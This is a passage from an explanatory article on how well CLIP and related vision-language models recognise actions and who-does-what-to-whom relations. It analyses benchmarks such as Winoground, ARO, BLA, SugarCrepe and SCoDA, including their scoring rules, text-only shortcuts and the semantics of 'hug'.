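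CLIP scored 74.3% on actions that involve only one person, which Zhao and colleagues test separately, for example with "a standing person" and "a sitting person". That was about the same as its score on actions between two things, but four of the other six models did better on the single-person actions. CLIP's relation score also fell from 71.1% when the objects filled much of the picture to 60.7% when they were small. Two people hugging in the background of a street scene would probably be harder for CLIP than the same hug in a close-up.

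### Why one "relation" score misleads

*VL-CheckList* also gives each model a single relation score. CLIP ranks fourth of seven with 64.2%, a figure that does not show its lead on actions or its failure on positions. OSCAR, which first runs an object detector on the picture, scores highest with 68.5%. It scored 69.6% on actions, below CLIP, and 72.6% on positions. Its overall score is lower than both, so it cannot be a simple average of the two.

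Even a proper average would depend on the mix of items. A collection with nine action items for every spatial one would give CLIP about 71.6%, and one with the opposite ratio would give the same model about 51.6%. Neither average would help much in judging whether CLIP recognises hugging.

CLIP may recognise actions better than spatial relations because actions can change how the people or things involved look. A hug changes the shape of the people involved, so CLIP can learn to associate the word "hugging" with a particular look. A cat and a table look much the same whether the cat is on the table or under it, so a model has to register their relative positions to choose the right preposition. The VALSE results are consistent with this difference: CLIP scores 75.6% when the foil replaces an action and 64.3% when it replaces a preposition.

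### Videos with the same nouns

*Verbs in Action*, from researchers at Oxford and Google, shows how much a test can depend on nouns. It uses MSR-VTT, a collection of 10- to 30-second video clips, and has the model choose among five captions for each clip. In the ordinary version, the four wrong captions come from other videos, so they usually mention different people and things. CLIP picked the right caption 91.1% of the time.

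In the harder version, one wrong caption differs from the right one only in its verb, and CLIP's score fell to 64.1%. If the clips in both versions are about equally difficult, CLIP would still rank the right caption above the three unrelated ones at least 91% of the time. In those cases, it must have ranked the right verb above the wrong one between 64% and 70% of the time. That is better than guessing, but much worse than the ordinary version suggests.

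Training on videos did not remove the problem. A CLIP-based model further trained on captioned videos scored 96.2% on the ordinary version and 73.7% on the harder one.

The researchers looked for the same effect in lists of actions, using 97 actions from Kinetics-400 that share a noun with another action, such as braiding, brushing and curling hair. Their baseline, a CLIP model they had trained further on short captioned videos, labelled 55.6% of clips correctly across all 400 actions and 52.1% across these 97. This small difference suggests that nouns help less when the model chooses from a list of short labels than when the wrong captions come from unrelated videos.

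They also tried to teach the model to pay more attention to verbs. PaLM, a language model from Google, rewrote training captions with different verbs, and the model learned to score these versions lower. One rewrite of "man is punching another man in the dark" was "man is hugging another man in the dark". Another replaced "punching" with "talking to" but also changed the dark to daylight, which made the caption easier to reject without using the verb.

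The added captions raised the score on the harder MSR-VTT test from 69.9% to 78.0%, but accuracy on Kinetics-400 only rose from 55.6% to 55.8%. Learning to reject a caption with the wrong verb did little to help the model name an action from a list. The 78.0% came from training that balanced how often each action appeared in true and false captions. Without this balancing, the model scored higher on MSR-VTT (80.5%) but lower on Kinetics-400 (54.5%). It overused the label "brushing hair", giving it to 33 clips of someone curling hair and labelling only 31 such clips correctly.

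### The same word in a short sentence and a full caption

When CLIP picks a caption with the wrong verb, it may have failed to recognise the action, or recognised it but lost that information among the other words. The tests above cannot distinguish between these explanations. *Where Does Composition Break?*, from September 2026, introduces SCoDA (Structured Compositional Diagnostics and Analysis), a test that can.

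SCoDA uses about 4,000 photographs from Visual Genome, in which people have annotated objects, their attributes and the relations between them. The researchers turn these annotations into captions with up to 12 objects, attributes and relations. For each of these, they write a foil, a caption that differs only in that word or phrase. They then make the same replacement in a short sentence. For a caption describing a brown sofa in a living room, "There is a sofa in the image" is tested against "There is a chair in the image". For a relation, the short sentence names both objects, as in "The sofa is in the living room".

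Suppose a caption c for image I contains N such words. Let c̃ᵢ be the caption with word i replaced, dᵢ the short sentence about word i, and d̃ᵢ the short sentence with the same replacement. With s as the similarity score, the shares of comparisons that the model gets right are

$$S_{\text{full}}(c)=\frac{\text{number of words } i \text{ with } s(I,c)>s(I,\tilde c_i)}{N}$$

$$S_{\text{short}}(c)=\frac{\text{number of words } i \text{ with } s(I,d_i)>s(I,\tilde d_i)}{N}$$

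Averaging S_short over all captions gives the model's recognition score, Rec, and averaging S_full gives its full-caption score, Comp. The integration gap is

$$\Delta = 1-\frac{\text{Comp}}{\text{Rec}}$$

The gap is the fraction of recognition lost in the full caption, not a difference in percentage points. A negative gap means that the rest of the caption helps recognition.

On captions made of objects and relations, CLIP ViT-B/32 had a recognition score of 68.9% and a gap of 3.6%, so its full-caption score was about 66.4%, or 2.5 points lower. Most of CLIP's errors already appeared with the short sentences. Qwen3-VL-8B, a generative vision-language model, had a recognition score of 89.4% and a gap of −0.3%. The researchers scored it by how likely it was to answer "yes" when asked whether the image shows the caption. Human annotators chose the right caption about 94% of the time, while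 language models without the pictures stayed close to 50%.

These percentages combine object words with relation words, and SCoDA gives no separate recognition score or gap for relations. CLIP's scores on the two could differ considerably. If two in five words were relations, 75% on objects and 60% on relations would give 69% overall. CLIP did better on captions made of objects and attributes, with a recognition score of 71.6% and a gap of 1.1%. This suggests that relations are harder than attributes, but not how hard they are.

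Even a separate score would not show whether CLIP notices a changed verb, because SCoDA's relations include prepositions such as "next to" as well as verbs such as "holding". The same mixture made the overall score in *VL-CheckList* misleading. SCoDA also replaces words and never swaps them, so a bag-of-words matcher could in principle do well on it.

### Fine-tuned versions of CLIP

SCoDA also compares six versions of CLIP ViT-B/32 that researchers have trained further to handle composed captions better, mostly with hard negatives or by drawing attention to particular words. All six score higher than the original CLIP on *SugarCrepe*, an older set of captions with words replaced, swapped or added. The table also includes three other models. The SCoDA figures are for captions of objects and relations, and the last column is calculated from the recognition score and the gap.

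| Model | *SugarCrepe* (%) | SCoDA recognition (%) | Gap (%) | SCoDA full caption (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 81.0 | 68.9 | 3.6 | 66.4 |
| NegCLIP | 85.0 | 72.6 | 3.7 | 69.9 |
| CE-CLIP | 87.0 | 71.9 | 5.0 | 68.3 |
| FSC-CLIP | 85.7 | 70.3 | 1.7 | 69.1 |
| CLIC | 84.0 | 70.0 | −0.8 | 70.6 |
| CLIP-CAE | 82.7 | 71.4 | 0.8 | 70.9 |
| MACCO | 84.7 | 70.2 | 1.0 | 69.5 |
| SigLIP 2 | 84.4 | 74.8 | 3.9 | 71.9 |
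| Perception Encoder | 88.2 | 72.9 | −3.1 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.7 | 89.4 | −0.3 | 89.7 |

The order of the six fine-tuned versions on full captions is almost the reverse of their order on *SugarCrepe*. CE-CLIP scores highest on *SugarCrepe* and lowest on full captions, while CLIP-CAE does the opposite. Their SCoDA scores differ by at most 2.6 points, so the exact order matters less than the fact that a large gain on one test went with a small gain on the other. All six improved on CLIP's full-caption score by between two and 4.5 points but remained far behind Qwen3-VL-8B.

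A small average gap can also hide a drop in accuracy on long captions. For most CLIP-type models, accuracy on the full captions falls as the captions get longer, while recognition in short sentences stays fairly steady. The gap widens especially sharply for SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, even though Perception Encoder's average gap is negative.

### What happens as captions get longer

SCoDA includes another test to find out which additions to a caption do the damage. The model must pick the true caption from five, and the four foils change only objects, only attributes or only relations. Chance is 20%. The researchers then fit a straight-line model to the results:

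$$\text{accuracy}_t=\alpha_t+\beta_{t,O}\,n_O+\beta_{t,A}\,n_A+\beta_{t,R}\,n_R+\varepsilon$$

Here t is the type of word that the foils change, and n_O, n_A and n_R are the numbers of objects, attributes and relations in the caption. Each β estimates how many percentage points accuracy changes when the caption gains one more object, attribute or relation word, respectively. α_t is a constant, and ε is what the line does not explain.

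"Self-load" is the change in accuracy as a caption gains more words of the type being tested, such as more relations when the foils change a relation. "Cross-load" is the change as it gains words of another type. In captions of objects and relations, CLIP ViT-B/32's accuracy on objects fell by 2.9 points with each extra object, and its accuracy on relations fell by 1.2 points with each extra relation. Its accuracy on relations fell by only 0.1 points with each extra object.

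This pattern held for most of the 15 models, but less reliably for relations than for objects and attributes. All the self-load estimates for relations were negative, but only 21 of 30 were statistically significant. For some models, extra objects lowered performance on relations as much as extra relations did. Qwen3-VL-8B also lost 2.7 points for each extra relation in captions of objects and relations.

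Self-load hardly matters for a caption that only describes two people hugging, because it contains just one relation. It would matter more for "a man hugs a woman while a boy chases a dog past a bench", but an effect of one or two points per relation is small compared with CLIP's errors on the short sentences.

Part of the cause may lie in the text encoder. The researchers compared the vector of each caption with the vectors of its foils, without pictures, and found that one wrong object changes a caption's vector less when the caption lists more objects. For CLIP ViT-B/32, the distance between a caption and a version with one object replaced shrank by 6.8% of its original size with each additional object, and by 3.2% with each additional attribute. They measured this only for objects and attributes, so it is not known whether the effect of a wrong verb shrinks in the same way.

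## Does CLIP know who is doing what to whom?

A model can reject a caption with the wrong verb without working out who is acting. Swap tests exchange who acts and who is acted on, so the verb alone can't identify the right caption. CLIP's results on these tests range from far below chance to slightly above it, and much of that variation comes from differences in the items and scoring rules.

### Winoground: the same words, two pictures

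*Winoground* has only 400 items. Four annotators with experience in vision and language research wrote the caption pairs and searched Getty Images, a commercial photo library, for a picture to match each caption. One item pairs "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" with "a lightbulb surrounding some plants".

To measure human performance, Thrush and colleagues showed crowd workers one picture and one caption at a time and asked whether the two matched. At least ten people judged each combination, and the share who answered yes served as its similarity score. The table compares the human group scores with the results of CLIP ViT-B/32, in percent.

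| Items | Number | CLIP, image-to-text | CLIP, text-to-image | CLIP, group | People, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 30.8 | 10.5 | 8.0 | 85.5 |
| Object swaps | 141 | 34.8 | 7.8 | 6.4 | 88.7 |
| Relation swaps | 233 | 22.7 | 8.6 | 5.6 | 86.7 |
| Swaps of both | 26 | 80.8 | 42.3 | 38.5 | 57.7 |
| Chance | | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 | |

CLIP beats chance only on image-to-text, and only narrowly, with a score of 30.8% (95% interval 25.0% to 36.5%). Its text-to-image score is far below chance, so on most items CLIP must have favoured the same picture for both captions. This kind of bias pushes scores below those of a random scorer. None of the other models in the study reached chance on the group score either, and the best of them, VinVL, got 14.5%.

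CLIP passed 32 items, or 8.0%, and ten of those are among the 26 items in the "both" row. Many of the 26 exchange parts of words or turn a noun into a verb, as in "presenting the watch" and "watching the present". The captions in such a pair share their word stems but not all their words, so even a bag-of-words matcher can tell them apart. On the remaining 374 items, CLIP passed 22, or 5.9%.

The "relation" row doesn't isolate role binding because its labels follow grammar. Exchanging two whole noun phrases counts as an object swap, so changing "a person holding up books" to "books holding up a person" falls under "object", although it reverses who holds what. Exchanging adjectives counts as a relation swap. One such item swaps "taller" and "shorter" in "the taller person hugs the shorter person". This reverses the roles, but the same row includes items such as "painting the white wall red",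 in which nobody does anything to anybody else. Thrush and colleagues give no separate result for the hugging item.

*Winoground* also avoids captions that identify people as men or women, because a photograph can't settle that. This rules out swaps like "the man hands a water to the woman", as well as the earlier hugging examples with a boy and a girl.

CLIP did especially badly on captions that describe two events, such as two old men hugging while two young men shake hands. It passed 10.3% of the items with one main predicate (roughly, one statement about the scene), but only two of the 108 items with two main predicates. People scored higher on the two-predicate items (93.5%) than on the one-predicate items (82.5%).

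Delisle and Perona have since rerun *Winoground* on CLIP and newer models. CLIP ViT-B/32 had a group score of 7.5%, close to the original figure. The highest score among the 14 dual encoders they list was 15.2%, from SO400M, a large version of SigLIP 2. That is twice CLIP's score, but after four years of larger models and better training data, it is still only about the chance level of 16.7%. With 400 items, the difference from chance is within the margin of error.

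A low score on *Winoground* is hard to attribute to confusion about who is doing what to whom, because the set mixes many kinds of swap and some items also require commonsense knowledge. Measuring a single ability takes many items of the same kind.

### ARO: turning a relation around

Yuksekgonul and colleagues assembled the ARO (Attribution, Relation, and Order) collection in 2022. Its relation test, Visual Genome Relation, contains 23,937 reversed relations, on which random guessing would score 50%.

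Yuksekgonul and colleagues generated the items automatically from Visual Genome, using a cleaned-up version of its annotations called GQA. They proceeded as follows:

1. They discarded every object whose width or height was less than a quarter of the picture's, so that the remaining objects are easy to see.
2. They listed the pairs of remaining objects that an annotator had linked with a relation, and dropped pairs from the same category, such as two dogs.
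3. They cropped the picture to the smallest rectangle that contains both objects, which removes most of the surroundings.
4. They put the two objects and the relation into a fixed sentence pattern for the true caption, and exchanged the objects for the foil.
5. They removed relations that hold in both directions, such as "near" and "next to", because the foil would be true as well.

CLIP ViT-B/32 chose the true caption over the reversed one 59% of the time (61% for verbs and 56% for spatial relations). X-VLM, a model that processes image and text together, scored 73% overall. FLAVA, another such model, scored 24%, so it chose the reversed caption about three times in four.

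The paper's text also gives CLIP's score as 63%, the starting point from which NegCLIP, a version fine-tuned on hard negatives, improved to 81%. In the results table, however, plain CLIP scored 59%, and the 63% belongs to a control version of CLIP that Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned on the same captioned photographs as NegCLIP but without the hard negatives.

### What goes into the 59%

The 59% is a macro average: the mean of the scores for the separate relations, with every relation counting equally. If the model gets a share a_r of the n_r items for relation r right, and there are R relations, the two ways of averaging are

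$$\text{macro average}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}a_r\qquad\qquad \text{average over items}=\frac{\sum_r n_r\,a_r}{\sum_r n_r}$$

The choice matters because some relations have far more items than others. "To the left of" and "to the right of" have 7,741 items each, probably because every pair of side-by-side objects yields one of each. Together they make up about 65% of the 23,937 items. "Feeding" has only ten, so in a macro average one "feeding" item counts as much as 774 "to the left of" items.

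The table shows CLIP's scores on ten of the relations. The last column gives the 95% interval for each score, roughly the range of true success rates that fit the result.

| Relation | Items | CLIP correct (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| to the left of | 7,741 | 49 | 48–50 |
| to the right of | 7,741 | 49 | 48–50 |
| on | 1,684 | 52 | 50–54 |
| wearing | 949 | 47 | 44–50 |
| holding | 142 | 58 | 50–66 |
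| riding | 51 | 71 | 57–81 |
| looking at | 31 | 84 | 67–93 |
| watching | 22 | 45 | 27–65 |
| carrying | 12 | 33 | 14–61 |
| feeding | 10 | 90 | 60–98 |

The interval comes from Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual plus-or-minus rule when there are few items:

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of items, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For "feeding", p is 0.9 and n is 10, which gives a range from about 60% to 98%, so CLIP could be nearly perfect at telling who feeds whom or only slightly better than chance.

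CLIP is clearly at chance on left and right, across 15,482 items, and so is every other model in the comparison, with scores between 49% and 52%. These two relations make up so many of the items that the overall result drops to about chance when every item counts equally. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Can Linguistic Knowledge Improve Multimodal Alignment in Vision-Language Pretraining?*, reran the relation test on the same version of CLIP and got 51.7%.

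The verb score also depends on the averaging method. "Wearing" makes up 949 of the roughly 1,900 verb items, and CLIP scores slightly below 50% on it. Counting all verb items equally gives CLIP about 54% on verbs instead of 61%. Without "wearing", the score is again about 61%, which is clearly better than chance over nearly 1,000 items. CLIP therefore prefers the correct order for many verbs by a modest margin, though some of that margin may come from the wording, since a sentence in which grass eats a horse is odd whatever the picture shows.

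### Why ARO says little about hugging

ARO's published scores for individual relations cover 45 of its 48 relations, and hugging is not among them. Only the released data could show whether it is one of the other three. The dataset probably contains few hugs because of how it was built. It excludes pairs from the same category, which removes a man hugging a man, and removes every hug between people if the categories are as broad as "person". It also excludes symmetric relations, a rule that could also remove hugging, depending on how strictly Yuksekgonul and colleagues applied it.

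None of the remaining verbs is a close substitute either. Wearing, sitting on and holding mostly connect a person with a thing. Verbs that could easily connect two people, such as carrying, feeding and watching, have between 10 and 22 items each, and some of those items may involve bags, animals or televisions. ARO is large overall, but for actions between people it is smaller than *Winoground*, so it measures them less precisely than its size suggests.

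### Leaving the relation out

A model that scores at chance when choosing between a caption and its reversal may be ignoring the relation word, or it may be registering the word but not its direction. To distinguish these possibilities, Wang and colleagues added a third caption, without the relation word, to ARO's pairs. For a picture of a girl in a shirt, the model ranks "the girl is wearing the shirt", "the shirt is wearing the girl" and "the girl and the shirt". The table gives the percentage of items on which CLIP ranked each caption first, where chance is 33.3%.

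| Items | Number | Correct | Exchanged | No relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | | 38.3 | 36.8 | 25.0 |
| to the left of | 7,741 | 41.5 | 41.0 | 17.5 |
| to the right of | 7,741 | 44.0 | 44.6 | 11.4 |
| Other spatial relations | 4,865 | 28.5 | 26.1 | 45.4 |
| wearing | 949 | 31.1 | 25.6 | 43.3 |
| 14 other verbs | 752 | 36.0 | 21.9 | 42.0 |

Across all items, CLIP usually prefers a caption that contains a relation, then picks the right direction about half the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that such models understand relation words but struggle to tell who initiates the action and who receives it.

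For CLIP, that conclusion comes mainly from the results on left and right. On the 14 verbs, CLIP's most common first choice is the caption with no relation. When it chooses one of the two captions with a verb, it picks the correct one about 62% of the time, close to the 61% in ARO. On the other spatial relations, the figure is 52%. CLIP seems to be better at the direction of verbs than of positions, just as it was better at noticing a replaced verb than a replaced preposition.

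Choosing "the girl and the shirt" is not really a mistake, because the caption is true of the picture and only leaves out that she is wearing it. CLIP is trained to match pictures with the captions that accompanied them on the web, and a plain list of two things may resemble those captions more than "the girl is wearing the shirt" does. CLIP's frequent choice of the list is therefore weak evidence that it cannot recognise the action.

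*Probing Conceptual Understanding of Large Visual-Language Models* (Schiappa, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023) includes a test called Probe-R, which also uses relations from Visual Genome but never swaps subject and object. Each of its 99,960 pictures comes with a correct description and two foils. One foil changes the relation to one that never occurs with that subject and object in the dataset. The other changes the subject to one that never occurs with that relation and object. The foils can be odd, such as "snow garnished with a man". A model that ignored word order could pass both kinds of item, so Probe-R measures only how strongly a model reacts to a wrong relation compared with a wrong subject.

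Schiappa and colleagues measured confidence as well as counting correct choices. They converted a model's scores for the true and false captions into shares that add up to 1, as CLIP does with its scores for labels, and averaged the true caption's share. All ten models they tested, including CLIP and SigLIP, did better when the false caption had the wrong subject than when it had the wrong relation. Schiappa and colleagues take this as a sign that the models attend more to objects than to the relations between them.

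Comparing the two kinds of foil within one model is sound, but comparing confidence between models is less so, because the share depends on the factor t that magnifies score differences, and each model has its own t. The relation foils may also be less reliable than the subject foils. Visual Genome's annotators used 2,456 relations in these descriptions, many of which probably overlap in meaning, so a randomly chosen relation can be true of a picture even though no annotator used it for that pair. A randomly chosen subject is much more likely to be absent from the picture, which makes it an easier foil.

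### Sentences about two people

Chen, Fernández and Pezzelle (2023), in *The BLA Benchmark*, come closer to the question of who does what to whom, because both participants in their sentences are people. BLA stands for Basic Language Abilities, and the sentences are of a kind that preschool children understand. For each of 613 photographs from Visual Genome, the part of the test on active and passive sentences offers two true sentences and two false ones:

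- "the woman feeds the man" (true)
- "the man is fed by the woman" (true)
- "the man feeds the woman" (false)
- "the woman is fed by the man" (false)

The two people must differ in type, such as a man and a woman, or at least in a visible attribute, such as a running player and a sitting player. The sentences use 43 verbs. Language models given only the sentences did no better than chance, so the false sentences are about as plausible as the true ones. This is an advantage over ARO, in which many reversed captions are absurd.

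Three members of the research team judged 50 of the items, and their majority vote was right 92% of the time. CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 50.08%, where chance is 50%.

The scoring rule makes this figure less informative than it looks. Chen and colleagues had CLIP rank the four sentences by similarity score, and counted the top two as its "true" answers. Suppose CLIP gives active sentences higher scores than passive ones in general. With invented numbers:

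| Sentence | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| the woman feeds the man (true) | 0.31 |
| the man feeds the woman (false) | 0.30 |
| the man is fed by the woman (true) | 0.27 |
| the woman is fed by the man (false) | 0.26 |

This model scores the true sentence above its reversed version in both voices, so it has the roles right. But its two highest-scoring sentences are the active ones, one true and one false, so the item counts as 50% correct. A model that strongly prefers either voice gets exactly 50% on every item, whether or not it can tell the roles apart. Comparing each true sentence only with the false one in the same voice would remove this problem. As it stands, the result is consistent with CLIP being unable to tell the roles apart, but does not establish it.

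The other models in the study judged each sentence separately, so this objection does not apply to them. ViLBERT and LXMERT, older models that combine image and text, scored 50.6% and 49.3%. BLIP2, which generates text, answered "yes" or "no" for each sentence and scored 64.2%.

Chen and colleagues also counted how often a model gave the same answer to all four sentences about a picture. ViLBERT did so on 87% of the items and BLIP2 on 55%. Chen and colleagues treat this as an inconsistency, since "the man holds the baby" and "the baby holds the man" cannot both be true. One of their examples is less clear-cut, with "the gentleman kisses the woman" labelled true and "the woman kisses the gentleman" labelled false. The models they show accepted all four sentences, which would be correct if the two people are kissing each other.

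### If Anna hugs Ben, does Ben hug Anna?

Hugging raises the same difficulty as kissing. Linguists call a relation symmetric if it always holds in both directions. "Dating" is symmetric, because if Sue dated Dan, then Dan dated Sue. Winter (2018) argues in *Symmetric predicates and the semantics of reciprocal alternations* that "hug" is not symmetric. A person can hug someone who doesn't hug back, or a lamppost, which can't.

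English treats hugging differently from most one-way actions. Gleitman and Partee (2020) describe a test for symmetric words. A word passes if it can appear with a plural subject and no object, and the sentence then has a reciprocal meaning. "Hug" passes because "John and Bill hug" means that they hug each other, while "John hugs" sounds incomplete. "Carry" and "push" fail, because "John and Bill pushed" does not mean that they pushed each other. Winter's examples show that a word can pass without being symmetric in the strict logical sense.

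According to Winter, "hug" can mean a directed action, in which one person hugs another, or a joint action by two people together. Two directed hugs don't necessarily add up to a joint one. If Sue hugged Dan while he was asleep, and Dan later hugged Sue while she was asleep, then each has hugged the other, but it would be wrong to say that Sue and Dan hugged. When two people hug, each is usually hugging the other, but this is a strong tendency and not a logical rule.

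A swap test has to use a directed sentence, "Anna is hugging Ben", with a picture of a one-sided hug. The joint sentences "Anna and Ben are hugging" and "Ben and Anna are hugging" mean the same thing, so a model that gives them equal scores is correct.

The cost of ignoring this is easy to calculate. Suppose a share m of the photographs in a hugging test show mutual hugs, and the test marks one of the two captions as false anyway. On those pictures a model has no basis for its choice and agrees with the label about half the time. If it gets a share a of the one-sided hugs right, its expected score is

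$$\text{score}=\frac{m}{2}+(1-m)\,a$$

If 80% of the hugs in a test were mutual, a perfect model would score only 60%. CLIP scores about the same on ARO's verbs, so the total alone wouldn't distinguish a perfect judge of hugs from a mediocre judge of clearly one-way actions. A test with two pictures has the same weakness if both show mutual hugs, because each caption is then true of both pictures and even a perfect model would pass only by luck.

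*All touches are not created equal*, a study of how observers interpret embraces, arranges them from equal to unequal. At the equal end is the "criss-cross" hug, where each person passes one arm above their partner's shoulder and the other below it, and neither has more physical control. A test of whether CLIP knows who is hugging whom would need photographs from the unequal end, for instance of one person reading a newspaper while another embraces them from behind.

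"Carry" avoids most of these problems. If Anna is carrying Ben, Ben is not carrying Anna, and a photograph normally makes it obvious who is off the ground. "Push" is nearly as good, though two people can push each other. The published results on such verbs cover too few items to stand in for results on hugging. In ARO, CLIP was right on four of the 12 items for carrying and nine of the ten for feeding, a total of 13 of 22, or 59%, with a 95% interval from about 39% to 77%.

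## Can a model pass these tests without looking at the relation?

A model can pass without looking at the relation when the wrong caption is implausible. ARO pairs "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse", and a model can choose correctly without the picture because grass doesn't eat horses. GPT-2, which takes only text, beat CLIP in much the same way on the VALSE items that swap the participants in an action.

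Hsieh and colleagues used two language models that never receive an image to measure how well this shortcut works. Vera estimates how plausible a statement is, and a grammar model estimates how well formed a sentence is. For each item, each model picked the caption it scored higher. The researchers compared the results with those of 17 CLIP models on ARO, *VL-CheckList* and a third collection, *CREPE*.

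*CREPE* (2022) treats a scene as a set of objects, attributes and relationships and builds captions from them. Its wrong captions replace one of these parts, swap two of them or add a negation. A program makes these edits by rule, so some of the results are nonsense, such as "Ground in a basket on the flowers." *CREPE* offers several wrong captions per picture, so random guessing scores well below 50%. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on some of the tasks.

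| Task | Better text-only model | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Best of 17 CLIP models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, reversed relations | 61.7 | 51.1 | 53.9 |
| ARO, exchanged attributes | 82.6 | 61.3 | 63.4 |
| ARO, shuffled COCO captions | 74.3 | 37.1 | 44.9 |
| *CREPE*, replacements | 43.7 | 22.3 | 27.6 |
| *CREPE*, swaps | 70.8 | 26.6 | 32.7 |
| *VL-CheckList*, objects | 82.5 | 87.0 | 87.9 |
| *VL-CheckList*, relations | 85.7 | 77.0 | 77.0 |

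A text-only model beat every CLIP model on nine of the ten tasks in the full comparison. The exception was the object task in *VL-CheckList*, where a plausible wrong noun is easy to find.

Vera's 61.7% on ARO's relation items understates the problem, because about 65% of those items concern left and right, and "the dog is to the left of the cat" is as plausible as its reverse. If Vera scored 50% on these items, and if the score counts every item equally, it got about 83% of the rest right.

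These results don't show that CLIP used the shortcut. A model that simply picked the most plausible caption would have scored about as well as Vera, and CLIP scored lower. The flaw does make a high score weaker evidence that a model recognises relations, because a model could get one without using the picture.

### How SugarCrepe rebuilds its foils

Hsieh and colleagues designed *SugarCrepe* to close this loophole. They started from COCO's captions and produced the foils in three steps.

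1. ChatGPT wrote the foils, with instructions to keep them fluent and sensible. For a replaced relation, it first located the relation in the caption, then proposed a new one, then wrote the new sentence. For a swap, it first had to answer whether exchanging two phrases would make sense at all.
2. People compared each foil with its photograph and discarded those that were true of it.
3. A program discarded further items until Vera and the grammar model could no longer tell the true captions from the foils.

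For the last step, the program calculated two gaps for each item i, one per text-only model:

$$g_i^{(1)}=M_1(\text{true caption}_i)-M_1(\text{foil}_i)\qquad g_i^{(2)}=M_2(\text{true caption}_i)-M_2(\text{foil}_i)$$

M₁ and M₂ are the scores from the two models, and a positive gap means that the model scored the true caption higher. Each item's two gaps place it in a square that runs from −1 to 1 on both axes. The program divided the square into 100 × 100 cells and paired each cell with the one opposite it across the centre. If one cell held 30 items and the opposite cell held 10, it kept all 10 and a random 10 of the 30. Each remaining item in which Vera scored the true caption higher is now matched by one in which it scored the foil higher by about the same margin. Both models then scored between 49% and 50% on every type of foil.

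A person also compared 100 of *SugarCrepe*'s swap foils with rule-made foils for the same captions, and judged *SugarCrepe*'s more sensible in 68 cases and the rule-made ones in 4. For "A woman standing behind a fence looking at an elephant", the rule produced a fence looking at an elephant, while ChatGPT produced an elephant looking at a woman.

### CLIP's scores by type of foil

The table shows the percentage of items on which a model or person chose the true caption. Chance is 50%.

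| Foil | Items | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Best of 17 CLIP models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced object | 1,652 | 90.9 | 96.9 | 100 |
| Replaced attribute | 788 | 80.1 | 88.1 | 99 |
| Replaced relation | 1,406 | 69.2 | 74.8 | 97 |
| Swapped objects | 246 | 61.4 | 67.5 | 99 |
| Swapped attributes | 666 | 64.0 | 74.9 | 100 |
| Added object | 2,062 | 77.2 | 93.1 | 99 |
| Added attribute | 692 | 68.8 | 86.1 | 99 |

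CLIP is much better at noticing a wrong object than a wrong relation, and it is worst at swaps. The relation score is stable across reruns. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (Li, Huang and Tian, 2026) reports 68.8% for the same model. The swap score is less certain because it comes from 246 items, which gives a 95% interval from about 55% to 67%.

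Neither row measures only actions between people. The instructions to ChatGPT covered "any action or spatial relationships", and one worked example changed "near" to "far from". Swapping two objects also doesn't always reverse who does what. Another worked example turned "A cat resting on a laptop next to a person" into a cat resting on a person next to a laptop, but the cat is the one resting in both.

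An overall score hides these differences. In their 2026 rerun, Delisle and Perona report 78.6% for CLIP ViT-B/32 and 84.3% for SigLIP 2 SO400M. Counting every item in the table equally gives CLIP 76.6%, averaging the seven types gives about 73%, and *Where Does Composition Break?* reports 81.0%. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of items. The rerun may have left out the additions, since its confidence interval is about as wide as 4,800 items would produce and *SugarCrepe* has 4,758 items without them. The four totals for this version of CLIP differ by up to about eight points, more than the 5.7 points between CLIP and SO400M in the rerun, so only totals from the same rerun are comparable.

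### Stronger text-only models

Filtering removes only the cues that the filtering models can detect. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, tried other text-only models on *SugarCrepe*. One was LLaMA2-13B, a general language model from Meta, which assigns a probability to a caption one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

$$\log P(C)=\log P(w_1)+\log P(w_2\mid w_1)+\dots+\log P(w_n\mid w_1,\dots,w_{n-1})$$

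Here w₁ to wₙ are the n tokens of caption C, and each term depends on the tokens before it. Udandarao and colleagues chose the caption with the higher total in one version and the higher average per token in another. The total tends to be higher for short captions, since each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Foils with an added object or attribute are longer than the true caption, so choosing by the total alone was right on 92.0% of the added objects and 93.6% of the added attributes. Choosing by the average per token was right on only 16.3% of the added objects.

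A captioning network trained on captions alone chose correctly on 74.2% of the replaced relations and 75.2% of the swapped objects, compared with 69.2% and 61.4% for CLIP. After further training on COCO, its score on relations rose to 81.7%. If that training included the test captions, memorisation could explain part of the rise, but the network was already ahead of CLIP before the COCO training. Averaged over the seven types of foil, the best text-only model scored 82.4% and CLIP 72.9%.

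This seems to be because COCO's annotators wrote the true captions and ChatGPT wrote the foils, so a model can learn which sentences sound like COCO captions. A different filter would not necessarily help. The grammar model that Hsieh and colleagues filtered with scored 53.1% on replaced relations in this study, but two other models from the same family scored about 63%, and Flan-T5, a larger language model, scored 74.0%.

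On VALSE's test of replaced actions, CLIP scored 75.6%, six points above the best text-only result of 69.6%, so some of its success must come from the picture. On the test of exchanged participants, LLaMA scored 88.6% from the text alone, while CLIP scored 68.6%.

*Where Does Composition Break?* balances its captions against three text-only models. Before balancing, Vera picked the true sentence in 72% of the paper's short relation pairs and GPT-2 in 71%. Balancing lowered the models' accuracy to about 50% but kept only 31% of the questions that involve objects and relations. A stronger text-only model might still find a pattern in the remaining questions. Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking true and false captions from the same source, offering more than one wrong caption, and matching captions and images in both directions.

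### Does a correct caption still win when the wording changes?

Developers often fine-tune CLIP on hard negatives, which are captions altered to make them false. The model may therefore learn to give any altered caption a lower score instead of checking it against the picture. Testing for this requires hard positives, which are captions reworded without becoming false. If the photograph shows people hugging, "two people embracing" should score higher than "two people shaking hands", just as "two people hugging" does.

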